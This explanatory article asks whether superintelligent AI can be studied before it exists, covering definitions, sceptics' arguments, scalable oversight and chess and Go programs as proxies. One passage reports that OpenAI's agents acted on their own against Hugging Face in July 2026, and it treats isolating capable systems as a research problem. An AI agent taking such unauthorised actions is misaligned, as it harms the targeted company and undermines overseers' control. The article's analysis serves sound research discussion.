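# Can superintelligent AI be studied before it exists? Feasibility, methods and the cost of unstudied questions

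## What superintelligent AI means and what studying it would involve

Superintelligent AI, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds people, including large groups of experts, at nearly all intellectual tasks. It differs from human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is about as capable as a typical person at most intellectual tasks. People who expect ASI want to know in advance how it would behave, how capable it would be and whether anyone could check its work. Researchers normally answer such questions by observing and experimenting on the system itself, but by most definitions no ASI exists yet.

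Some researchers think there is little to study yet, because nobody knows what a superintelligent system will look like inside. Others think existing systems and theory can already answer some questions about it, and that if this work is neglected, whether people are prepared will depend on luck.

### Definitions

The British mathematician Irving John Good described the idea of superintelligent AI before it had that name. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". From this definition, he argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and to leave human intelligence far behind. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper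 quote this argument at length in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

Good's definition uses the cleverest person as its standard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the book *Superintelligence* (2014), wrote more broadly of an intellect that far outdoes human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes this wording in a sample of rival definitions. "Virtually all" allows for a few exceptions, but Bostrom's sentence doesn't specify how large the lead must be or which domains are of interest.

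In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), a group at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, tried to turn this sort of wording into something closer to a scale. They rate a system separately on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks it does that well. From the "competent" level upwards, the comparison includes only people with the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared with adults who are literate and fluent in English. Their levels are listed below, with placements from 2023 that they call approximate.

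| Level | Performance | Example on one kind of task | Example across a wide range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers | None (this would be AGI in the usual sense) |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
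| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every person | The protein program AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks make up the wide range. They also hesitated to set the share of those tasks a system must master, but guessed it would be very high and probably below 100 per cent.

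Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a much higher threshold in *From AGI to ASI*, although two of them, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, had also worked on the levels above. They define an ASI as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A group of that size is roughly a whole specialised research field or a large corporation.

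Limiting people to 2010 technology keeps the standard fixed. Better tools make people more capable, so "better than people" would otherwise become harder to achieve over time. In the extreme case, a group of experts could match any ASI by building one and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues think ten years would not be enough to do this with 2010 technology.

They also considered calling a system an ASI once a large group of people could add nothing to its performance. They set this aside, partly because it suggests that people have become obsolete, although someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile. Under the definition they kept, an ASI might be hard to recognise even for people with access to it, because nobody could stage the contest with ten thousand experts for more than a few tasks.

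### Three things that go by the name "superhuman"

A narrow superhuman system is better than every person at one kind of task and may be useless at everything else. AlphaFold cannot write a letter, but it predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, and Morris and colleagues judge that it does this better than the world's top scientists. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo from the category of ASI.

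An AI could also outdo people by doing the same things they do, but faster or in many copies. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives his terms for these as speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence. Software has large advantages here because an operator can copy a program together with everything it has learned, pause it, or move it to a faster computer. How much this helps depends on the task. In the guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, a person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would finish only slightly sooner than one. An experiment on a living organism can go no faster than the organism's own processes, unless someone can simulate them well enough.

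Bostrom uses "superintelligent" to mean better than people in general, as do Genewein and colleagues. This requires outperforming people across a broad range of tasks, and usually doing better work as well as more of it. Bostrom's "quality superintelligence" could do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot.

The boundary between "more" and "better" is not sharp. Genewein and colleagues would count millions of instances working in parallel as a single ASI if together they met the threshold, but they leave open which kinds of problem a large enough group of human-level systems would meet it on. The distinction still matters in practice to anyone supervising the work. Given time, a reviewer could follow any page produced by ten thousand fast copies of a competent engineer. If a system is better in general, the reviewer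 may not be able to tell whether the page is right, even with more time.

### Whether superintelligence is already here

The newest general-purpose models in November 2026 included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*. In that month's most striking claim, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reported on 23 November that the proof was still under scrutiny. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, treated it as settled on 26 November, but Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, still called it a "claimed proof" on 28 November. General-purpose systems solve advanced problems in mathematics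 and science but make basic errors in projects with many steps, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as cited in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. Genewein and colleagues, whose text includes results from the same month, describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count even as AGI.

By the common definitions, superintelligent AI does not exist yet. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, defines it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes that definition and reported in September 2026 that nobody had achieved it. In the article, Max Tegmark of MIT thinks people are close to being outsmarted, while Melanie Mitchell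 of the Santa Fe Institute thinks present systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans, but neither claims that superintelligence already exists. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on 19 November that experts thought it might arrive as soon as 2027.

The blogger Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* that superintelligent AI already exists. Before language models, he says, computers had vastly more memory than people and calculated vastly faster, but nobody called that intelligence because it was so narrow. Language models added roughly human-level skill with language, concepts and patterns. The combination can read an entire scientific literature in minutes, or be an expert in every subject at once, which no human can. Smith grants that people are still better at some things, but replies that human abilities are unevenly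 distributed, or "jagged", too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

Much of this is compatible with the other side's position. The abilities on Smith's list mostly involve speed, memory and breadth of knowledge, and he thinks AI may never get much better than people at taste and judgement. Such a system would not meet any definition of superintelligence that includes "virtually all". It is closer to a case that Genewein and colleagues mention in passing, a system that reaches expert level in a broad set of fields but goes no higher. They think that system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between AGI and ASI as they use the terms.

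Part of Smith's argument doesn't depend on how superintelligence is defined. He holds that control of the planet never required superiority at everything, since humans won it from animals that outdid them in several ways. He guesses that present AI could already defeat humanity if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, capable robots, and a fully automated chain of AI production, though he admits he might be wrong. If he is right, much of what people fear from an ASI could arrive before any system meets the definition, and research that waits for such a system would be late.

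Elon Musk made a similar claim with much less argument. On 22 November, in a reply to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, he declared that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. He neither named the model nor offered specific evidence, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* points out. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. His objection is weaker against the definition used by Morris and colleagues, which does not require a general system to have physical skills. A proof in one field also does not establish much about ability in other fields. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies the underlying weakness in such claims about AGI, which is that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and whoever makes the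 claim chooses the tasks.

### Some terms, with chess as the example

**Ground truth** is the correct answer, known independently of the system under test. In a chess puzzle with a forced checkmate, anyone can confirm the mate by playing through the replies.

**A benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. An example is a set of 500 puzzles, with one point for each solution.

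**Saturation** is the point at which the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Once every strong program solves all 500 puzzles, the score cannot show which is stronger. Genewein and colleagues expect several well-known tests to saturate quickly, including GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions.

A **proxy system** is an existing system that researchers study in place of one that does not exist yet. For example, they can study a chess program to learn how people might deal with a stronger and more general machine.

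**Distribution shift** is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which people use it. A program that learned from ordinary games may play badly in a position that never arises in ordinary play.

Distribution shift is a concern for research methods as well as for programs. A supervision technique that works on today's models was tested under conditions that an ASI would change.

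### Four ways to study a system one does not have

Researchers can study narrow superhuman systems, which already beat every human at a particular task. In a game, the rules determine the winner regardless of human opinion. Researchers can look for the mistakes such a program still makes, or find out how much of its play human experts can understand. But studying a chess program cannot show them how a system behaves when it is that far ahead of humans in everything, including dealing with people.

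Another approach recreates, at a lower level of ability, the gap expected between an ASI and those judging its work. Researchers can easily have a weak judge assess a system that is stronger than the judge but weaker than an expert. They choose tasks with known answers, hide those answers from the judge, and count how often the judge accepts bad work. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the judge is itself a model. Researchers train a stronger model on its judgements, then check the stronger model's output against the answers they held back. Both designs belong to scalable oversight, the search for ways that people or weaker systems can judge work they could not do or fully check unaided. Applying the results to ASI requires assuming that the large gap will resemble the small one, which the experiments do not test.

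Another method is extrapolation, in which researchers measure a quantity over several years, fit a curve and extend it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power effectively available for AI grows about tenfold a year, counting better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms. It is harder to predict what abilities a given amount of computing power will produce. They describe extrapolation as approaching ASI from below, and warn that actual ASI may be very different from what the extended curve suggests.

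Theory can establish upper limits that hold for any system, whoever builds it and however. Some come from physics, such as the speed of light. Others come from logic, such as the proof that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, has the best possible average performance over all computable tasks when simpler tasks carry more weight, but no actual computer could run it. Limits like these do not depend on a trend continuing, but they are often too loose to answer the questions people care about. Genewein and colleagues give chess as an example. Provably perfect play would need an exhaustive search of a game tree too large for any computer, so an ASI will not achieve it, but a program can beat every human champion while playing far below that limit.

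## The argument that there is little to study yet

Prominent sceptics often accept that superintelligent AI is possible. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, as he told James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (2026). What the sceptics doubt is that anyone can do much useful work on such systems now. Their argument has four premises:

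- Science needs an object, and no superintelligent system exists.
- The concept is too vague for anyone to measure.
- Engineers will build future systems differently, so findings about today's systems will expire.
- Speculation about the future draws attention and money away from harm that AI is doing now.

All but the last of these claims are mainly empirical, so evidence could show them to be wrong. The last, the complaint about attention, mainly concerns priorities, so people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about it. The argument also depends on there being time to wait, an assumption its supporters often leave unstated.

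### Mars and the jet engine

Andrew Ng made the best-known comparison in February 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. In an interview carried by Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said a colony there might be crowded and polluted centuries from now, with people dying, but nobody can do anything productive about it today. Evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he did not know how to work on it productively, but he was happy for others to try. A year later, Fortune (2016) quoted him as saying that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

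Ng was making both a forecast and a claim about research. Others have since forecast much earlier dates. By November 2026, according to Croxton, experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. They may be wrong, but "hundreds of years" is no longer a safe assumption. Ng kept to his conclusion. In an interview from the ChatGPT period, which OODA Loop introduces, he explained why he thought warnings of extinction were overblown.

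Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered the Mars comparison in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Companies are spending heavily to create superhuman AI, so he thought a better comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. He also asked readers to imagine an asteroid due to hit the Earth in several decades. Nobody would wait until the year before to start work, because when to start depends on how long the work will take as well as when the asteroid will hit.

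In an earlier reply to sceptics, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell and Allan Dafoe recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason to distrust an expert who is sure that a technology is far off, but it is only one case. Experts have also expected technologies too soon; fusion power, for example, has taken much longer than they predicted.

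TechSpot quotes LeCun as saying that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, when nobody had invented one. But Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, and before he first ran an engine in 1937, engineers could analyse his design on paper and test compressors, burners and heat-resistant metals separately. LeCun could fairly reply that Whittle had a design and that nobody has an agreed one for superintelligence. Even so, the history suggests that useful work on a machine's safety can begin before the machine exists.

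LeCun gave a different version of the argument in TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He said nobody would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on board without testing it. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering and fine-tuning, he argued, and he expects the same for AI. TIME's editors added a note about the deaths that trial and error had caused.

Trial and error worked in aviation because a crash left everyone else alive to learn from it. For superintelligence, its success depends on early failures being small, easy to notice and similar to later ones. LeCun expects AI to reach the intelligence of a rat, then a dog and then a person, which would allow many chances to test it along the way. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks superintelligence could come quickly and perhaps suddenly, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta,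 dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026). The jet comparison therefore depends on LeCun being right that progress will be gradual.

LeCun has kept his position through 2026, including after July, when OpenAI's agents acted on their own against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that he blamed people for running the agents in badly isolated environments, and said the agents had done what their designers built them to do. If he is right, the incident is evidence against the idea of AI escaping control. It also shows that isolating a capable system, and checking that the isolation works, is already a research problem.

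Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, takes a position between the two sides. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that people, including those who work on AI, reason badly about systems they have not seen. He therefore gave more weight to releasing systems gradually than he had when his company set out to build superintelligence without releasing products along the way. He also expected AI companies to become much more cautious once the power of their systems was obvious to them.

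Sutskever agrees with LeCun that people learn mostly from contact with real systems. But he concludes that this contact should be arranged early because superintelligence is hard to imagine. His plan works only if each release is safe enough to learn from and the last system before superintelligence resembles superintelligence itself.

### The objection from vagueness

Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, says AGI is hard to examine empirically because it has no consistent definition. He says the same of the "singularity", a supposed point at which machine progress transforms the world beyond recognition. In Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?*, he adds that much could happen to society without AI crossing any such threshold. Grba (2025) complains in *Insidious Imaginaries* that vague concepts make room for unfounded claims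 of both catastrophe and technological paradise.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a deeper objection in his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argued that intelligence is not a single quantity, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of nuts, and nobody can say how that ranks it against people. This is a good argument against ranking all minds on a single scale, but it has less force against definitions that compare AI with people task by task, like the one Genewein and colleagues use. A system that beat large groups of experts at virtually every task would be ahead however anyone weighted the tasks.

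LeCun also co-wrote the most detailed recent attack on the usual terms, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper denies that even human intelligence is general, because people are good at what evolution needed them to do and don't notice what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess because other people are so bad at it, but a program on an ordinary computer can beat him easily.

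Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they find that the popular ones fail. To show that full generality is not feasible, they cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method works best on every possible problem. They also argue that a system spreading a fixed amount of energy over an unlimited number of tasks has almost none for each. They reject definitions based on human abilities because these apply the word "general" to something that is not general. Their judgements are sometimes loose. For example, they list OpenAI's wording, about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, twice under different names, and fault it once for inconsistency and once for being impossible to assess.

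They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a better goal. Such a system could learn to do any human task better than people can, as well as useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns something new. They expect specialised systems to reach this goal first, because a program that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably do each worse than a specialised program would.

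Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to the claim that human intelligence is specialised. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of any of these, so in practice people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

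Both sides can be right about this, and the question matters little for superintelligence. "Virtually all tasks of human interest" are a very small part of all possible tasks, and the "no free lunch" theorem does not rule out one system doing well across that small part. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a broad system could match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one, which from the outside would look much like a general system.

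The proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues improves on the old definitions in one way, because researchers can already measure learning speed on existing systems. But it still has the problem it was meant to solve. To confirm that a system can learn to beat people at *any* human task, someone would still have to choose the tasks, and the proposal leaves open what makes a task useful.

Genewein and colleagues respond to the vagueness objection by arguing that researchers don't need a sharp boundary. They use the Legg–Hutter score, an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, which the ideal agent AIXI maximises. On this scale, intelligence is a continuum, and AGI and ASI are regions of it. As long as the two regions are far apart, researchers can discuss how a system might move from one to the other without fixing where either begins.

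This defines where the line is but doesn't show how close we are to it. Nobody can calculate the Legg–Hutter score of a real system, and Genewein and colleagues say they do not use it literally. They also warn that real systems may be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, even if the ideal measure rises smoothly.

Other researchers have written definitions that someone could apply. According to *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a superintelligent system must beat teams of experts on every family of tasks in a test, with both sides working under the same limits on cost and equipment. For each family, the margin is

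m = (A − H) / (s / √n)

Here A and H are the average quality of the AI's work and the experts' work, s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between them, and n is the number of tasks. The AI passes a family if m reaches a set value, such as 2. It must also keep improving itself at an increasing rate and score close to the maximum for both coordination and physical embodiment.

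The formula shows that a vague definition can be made precise, but also that the precise version can be wrong. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, the AI leads by an average of 1 point, and s is 10. With 25 tasks, m is 0.5 and the AI fails. With 400 tasks, m is 2 and the AI passes with the same 1-point lead. The formula measures how sure testers can be that the AI leads at all, but superintelligence is supposed to mean a very large lead. Adding a minimum size for the lead would fix this.

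Critics are right that much of the public debate about superintelligence is vague, but this does not show that studying it is impossible. It does mean that anyone who reports a result about superintelligence must say which definition the result applies to.

### Whether future systems will be built differently

LeCun also makes the main case that today's systems are the wrong ones to study. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, learn to predict text. In *Learning Abstractions* he gives three reasons why he thinks this will not lead to superintelligence:

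- Nobody can predict the physical world in full detail. A system has to find an abstract description that leaves out what is unpredictable, as physicists do when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the individual molecules.
- An LLM on its own has no model of the world with which to predict what an action would do, so it cannot plan by comparing the results of different actions.
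- Companies improve LLMs by training them on answers from experts, but there is no end to the questions people might ask. A system that seemed brilliant can fail at something basic because nobody covered that version of the question.

Yann LeCun concludes that superintelligence still needs several conceptual breakthroughs, and he has repeated this all year. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that LLMs were not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence*, 2026). He is working on a different design that makes its predictions in an abstract form.

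It is unclear how many researchers agree with LeCun. In January, Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) called his view of LLMs "more or less consensus". By May, Hassabis spoke of "the foothills of the singularity" and thought AGI possible within five years. His colleague Oriol Vinyals was more cautious, saying in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) that today's models would have looked like AGI to him seven years ago but still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. In the autumn, Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at LeCun's former employer Meta, announced that superintelligence was arriving and that coming models could automate AI research, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

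The design change that LeCun expects may also be gradual. He acknowledges that some current systems are no longer pure LLMs, because they generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to choose the best. He calls this a primitive form of the search that he thinks intelligence needs. If designs change gradually, researchers can repeat their experiments on each new kind of system and see which results still hold.

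If the break is instead complete, a finding about where an LLM stores a particular fact would be worthless. But some questions do not depend on the design, such as how a person should check work they could not have done themselves. The advantages that come from being software do not depend on it either. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical copies of an AI could directly share what each one learns, down to the raw signals that adjust the network during training, whereas people have to put what they know into words. This would also be true of LeCun's design. It is harder to say how far *experimental* results carry over from one system to another, because that depends on more than the design.

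LeCun's own claims about safety are also hard to reconcile with the idea that early conclusions become outdated. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* describes him as confident that AI can be made safe by design, through systems that pursue objectives set for them. If he can reach this conclusion about machines that nobody has built, other people can examine it now, for example by testing whether engineers can write objectives for a small system of this kind that it won't satisfy in unwanted ways.

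### Whether there is time to wait

Waiting for the real system makes sense if progress from human-level AI to superintelligence takes decades, but not if it takes months. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in detail against the fast version in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He takes the hypothesis to be that Good's intelligence explosion will happen, with growth accelerating until machines are so far ahead of people that they largely decide what happens to humanity. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may come close to the human level, but he disputes the assumed growth.

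Exponential growth is often too slow for what the hypothesis describes. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty years. So most writers assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and intelligence reaches infinity on a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

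World population once seemed to follow a curve of this kind, and a well-known model from 1960 had it becoming infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad thinks that a claim as strong as sustained hyperbolic growth needs equally strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect a slowdown:

- **Good ideas become harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs. In the 2000s it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold over that time, and companies made up the difference with far more people and money.
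- **One slow step can hold up everything else.** If nine-tenths of a program's running time could shrink to nothing and the last tenth could not shrink at all, the program would run only ten times faster.
- **Growth meets physical limits.** The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a chip overheats if it carries too much power.
- **More computing power brings less than proportional gains.** In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best in a straight line.

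The last of these depends heavily on the scale of measurement. Players' strength in chess and Go is usually given as an Elo rating, which is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above can expect to score about a hundred times as much. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in this ratio. Thorstad invites his opponents to offer a measure on which performance grows exponentially. The ratio is such a measure, although nobody has shown that it measures intelligence better than the Elo rating does.

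Thorstad is more convincing when he criticizes the arguments on the other side. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing was not very different from an average person, yet designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Chalmers's argument also treats intelligence and design skill as the same thing, although many of Turing's contemporaries were probably cleverer than Turing and designed no computers.

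Bostrom models the rate of change of intelligence as the design effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to make a system more intelligent. Growth explodes if effort is high and recalcitrance stays low. Bostrom expects low recalcitrance partly because of larger training datasets and better hardware. Thorstad accepts that these would help, but sees no reason to think they would keep helping for long enough.

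Genewein and colleagues agree with part of this. They call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and expect limits to slow growth well before it becomes infinite. But nobody knows where those limits lie for AI that does AI research, so they recommend tracking how much of that research AI has taken over. They also describe three routes to superintelligence besides self-improvement: larger versions of present systems, new kinds of AI, and very large groups of AIs working together.

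If Thorstad is right, superintelligent AI is unlikely to arrive suddenly but could still arrive slowly. He argued this from records of drugs, computer chips and board games, which shows that researchers can study how a superintelligent system would come about before one exists.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a broader case for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and adoption by people and organisations. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners first had to rearrange their entire layout around it. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They think the useful question about a future system is how much power people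 give it, rather than how intelligent it is. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion, which can be tested in contests between the two.

Genewein and colleagues, however, estimate that the cost of running a given AI task falls by at least three quarters each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years, so AI could have large effects even if the best systems stopped improving. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that price was never the main obstacle to adoption. Their argument is weaker when the adopter is an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works, without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise. Slow adoption in the wider economy is therefore poor evidence about how soon a laboratory will have a superintelligent system.

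### Present harms

Singh's main complaint is that AGI takes resources "away from the problems that actually matter", by which he means systems that already produce racist, sexist and false output. Ng made a similar argument in an interview with Stanford GSB (2017), saying that hype about evil AI was covering up a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs. Grba says that researchers who study existential risk prefer hypothetical dangers to disasters for which there is plenty of evidence, while organisations go on using AI systems that are already harmful.

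Part of this argument is a factual claim that one concern displaces the other, which has some support. Thorstad writes that belief in the singularity hypothesis helped to move charitable giving away from global health and development, which is a real loss if he is right that the hypothesis is badly supported. But some of the work serves both concerns. If LeCun is right about what went wrong in July, research on isolating AI agents would have prevented harm in 2026 and would also be useful for more powerful systems.

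The rest is a judgement about how to weigh a harm that is certain against a larger one that may never happen. Evidence about AI can change the probabilities, but it cannot determine how much a small chance of disaster should count.

Even the probabilities depend partly on questions that are not technical. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the dispute over whether AI will transform society to three questions that knowing how the systems work does not settle: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what course technology takes over the long term. They put a heavy burden of proof on anyone who calls the transformation inevitable. They also describe a risk that Ng and Singh leave out. People who think superintelligence is coming have a reason to try to build it first, so research that makes it seem close could help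 to bring it closer.

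## Go and chess programs stronger than human champions

Chess and Go programs have been beating the best human players for years, so anyone who wants to study a narrow superhuman system can download one. Researchers have looked inside these programs for ideas that people could learn, and have also found ways to beat the programs.

### Measuring strength above the human range

Once a program wins every game against people, further games against them reveal little about its strength. In 2017 AlphaGo Master, a version of DeepMind's Go program, beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0. Either a slightly better player or a vastly better one could have won by that score. A few months later a newer version, AlphaGo Zero, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts. That result gives a much better idea of the gap in strength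 between the two programs.

Developers turn such results into Elo ratings. After a game the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was a surprise. The ratings then predict future scores:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here E is player A's expected score per game against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, and R_A and R_B are their ratings. If A's rating is 800 points higher, the exponent is −800/400 = −2, so E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99 points in 100 games. Conversely, a score of 89–11 corresponds to a lead of about 360 rating points.

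Beheim (2025) reports in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that no human Go player has been rated above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Under the Elo formula, that gap gives the best human about one win in 1,600 games. Beheim points out that a rating like AlphaGo Zero's can only come from programs playing each other, because people would lose every game.

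Elo ratings have no maximum, so they don't saturate as benchmarks do. Researchers have also used them to model how weak supervisors might oversee strong systems. But a rating only summarises who beats whom, so it doesn't show how close a program is to perfect play. Comparing AlphaGo Zero's rating with those of people also relies on a chain of intermediate programs, and the comparison is valid only if skill at beating one opponent carries over to others.

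### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. The chess concepts it learned could therefore have had nothing in common with human ones, which would have made its moves hard for people to understand. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), which former world champion Vladimir Kramnik co-wrote, looked for human chess concepts inside the system.

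AlphaZero combines a neural network, which estimates the likely result of a position and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network. It processes each position in 20 layers, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers called activations. The team took positions from 100,000 games in a chess archive and calculated the values of a set of chess concepts in each position. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still had both bishops. Harder ones, such as how safe the king was, came from the scoring code of the chess program Stockfish, and the team wrote another 116 concepts themselves.

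They then trained a "probe" for each concept, a formula that multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results. If a probe can predict the concept in positions it was not trained on, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form. A probe with so many inputs might fit almost anything, so the team also checked whether probes could predict random numbers. They trained further probes on the raw board to see whether the network had computed anything that was not already easy to read from the placement of the pieces.

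The probes predicted many human concepts better from the activations than from the raw board. Many of these concepts emerged at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results. Early on, the pieces each side had left best predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. King safety and piece mobility became good predictors only later.

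This is good evidence that a system can arrive at human ideas without human teaching, at least in chess. It is weaker evidence about how AlphaZero chooses its moves, because a probe finds only a correlation, and the network might never use the information the probe detects. Probes also find only what researchers thought to look for, and even for those things their predictions were incomplete.

Later work on a different chess network was less encouraging. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which they credit for its stronger play. They conclude that the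 network drifts towards "alien representations". The deeper layers may instead store the same concepts in a form that their methods could not read. Either way, someone inspecting this network would understand less about the layers behind its stronger play than about the early ones.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Probes for human concepts cannot find knowledge that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for such knowledge and tried to teach it to some of the world's best chess players.

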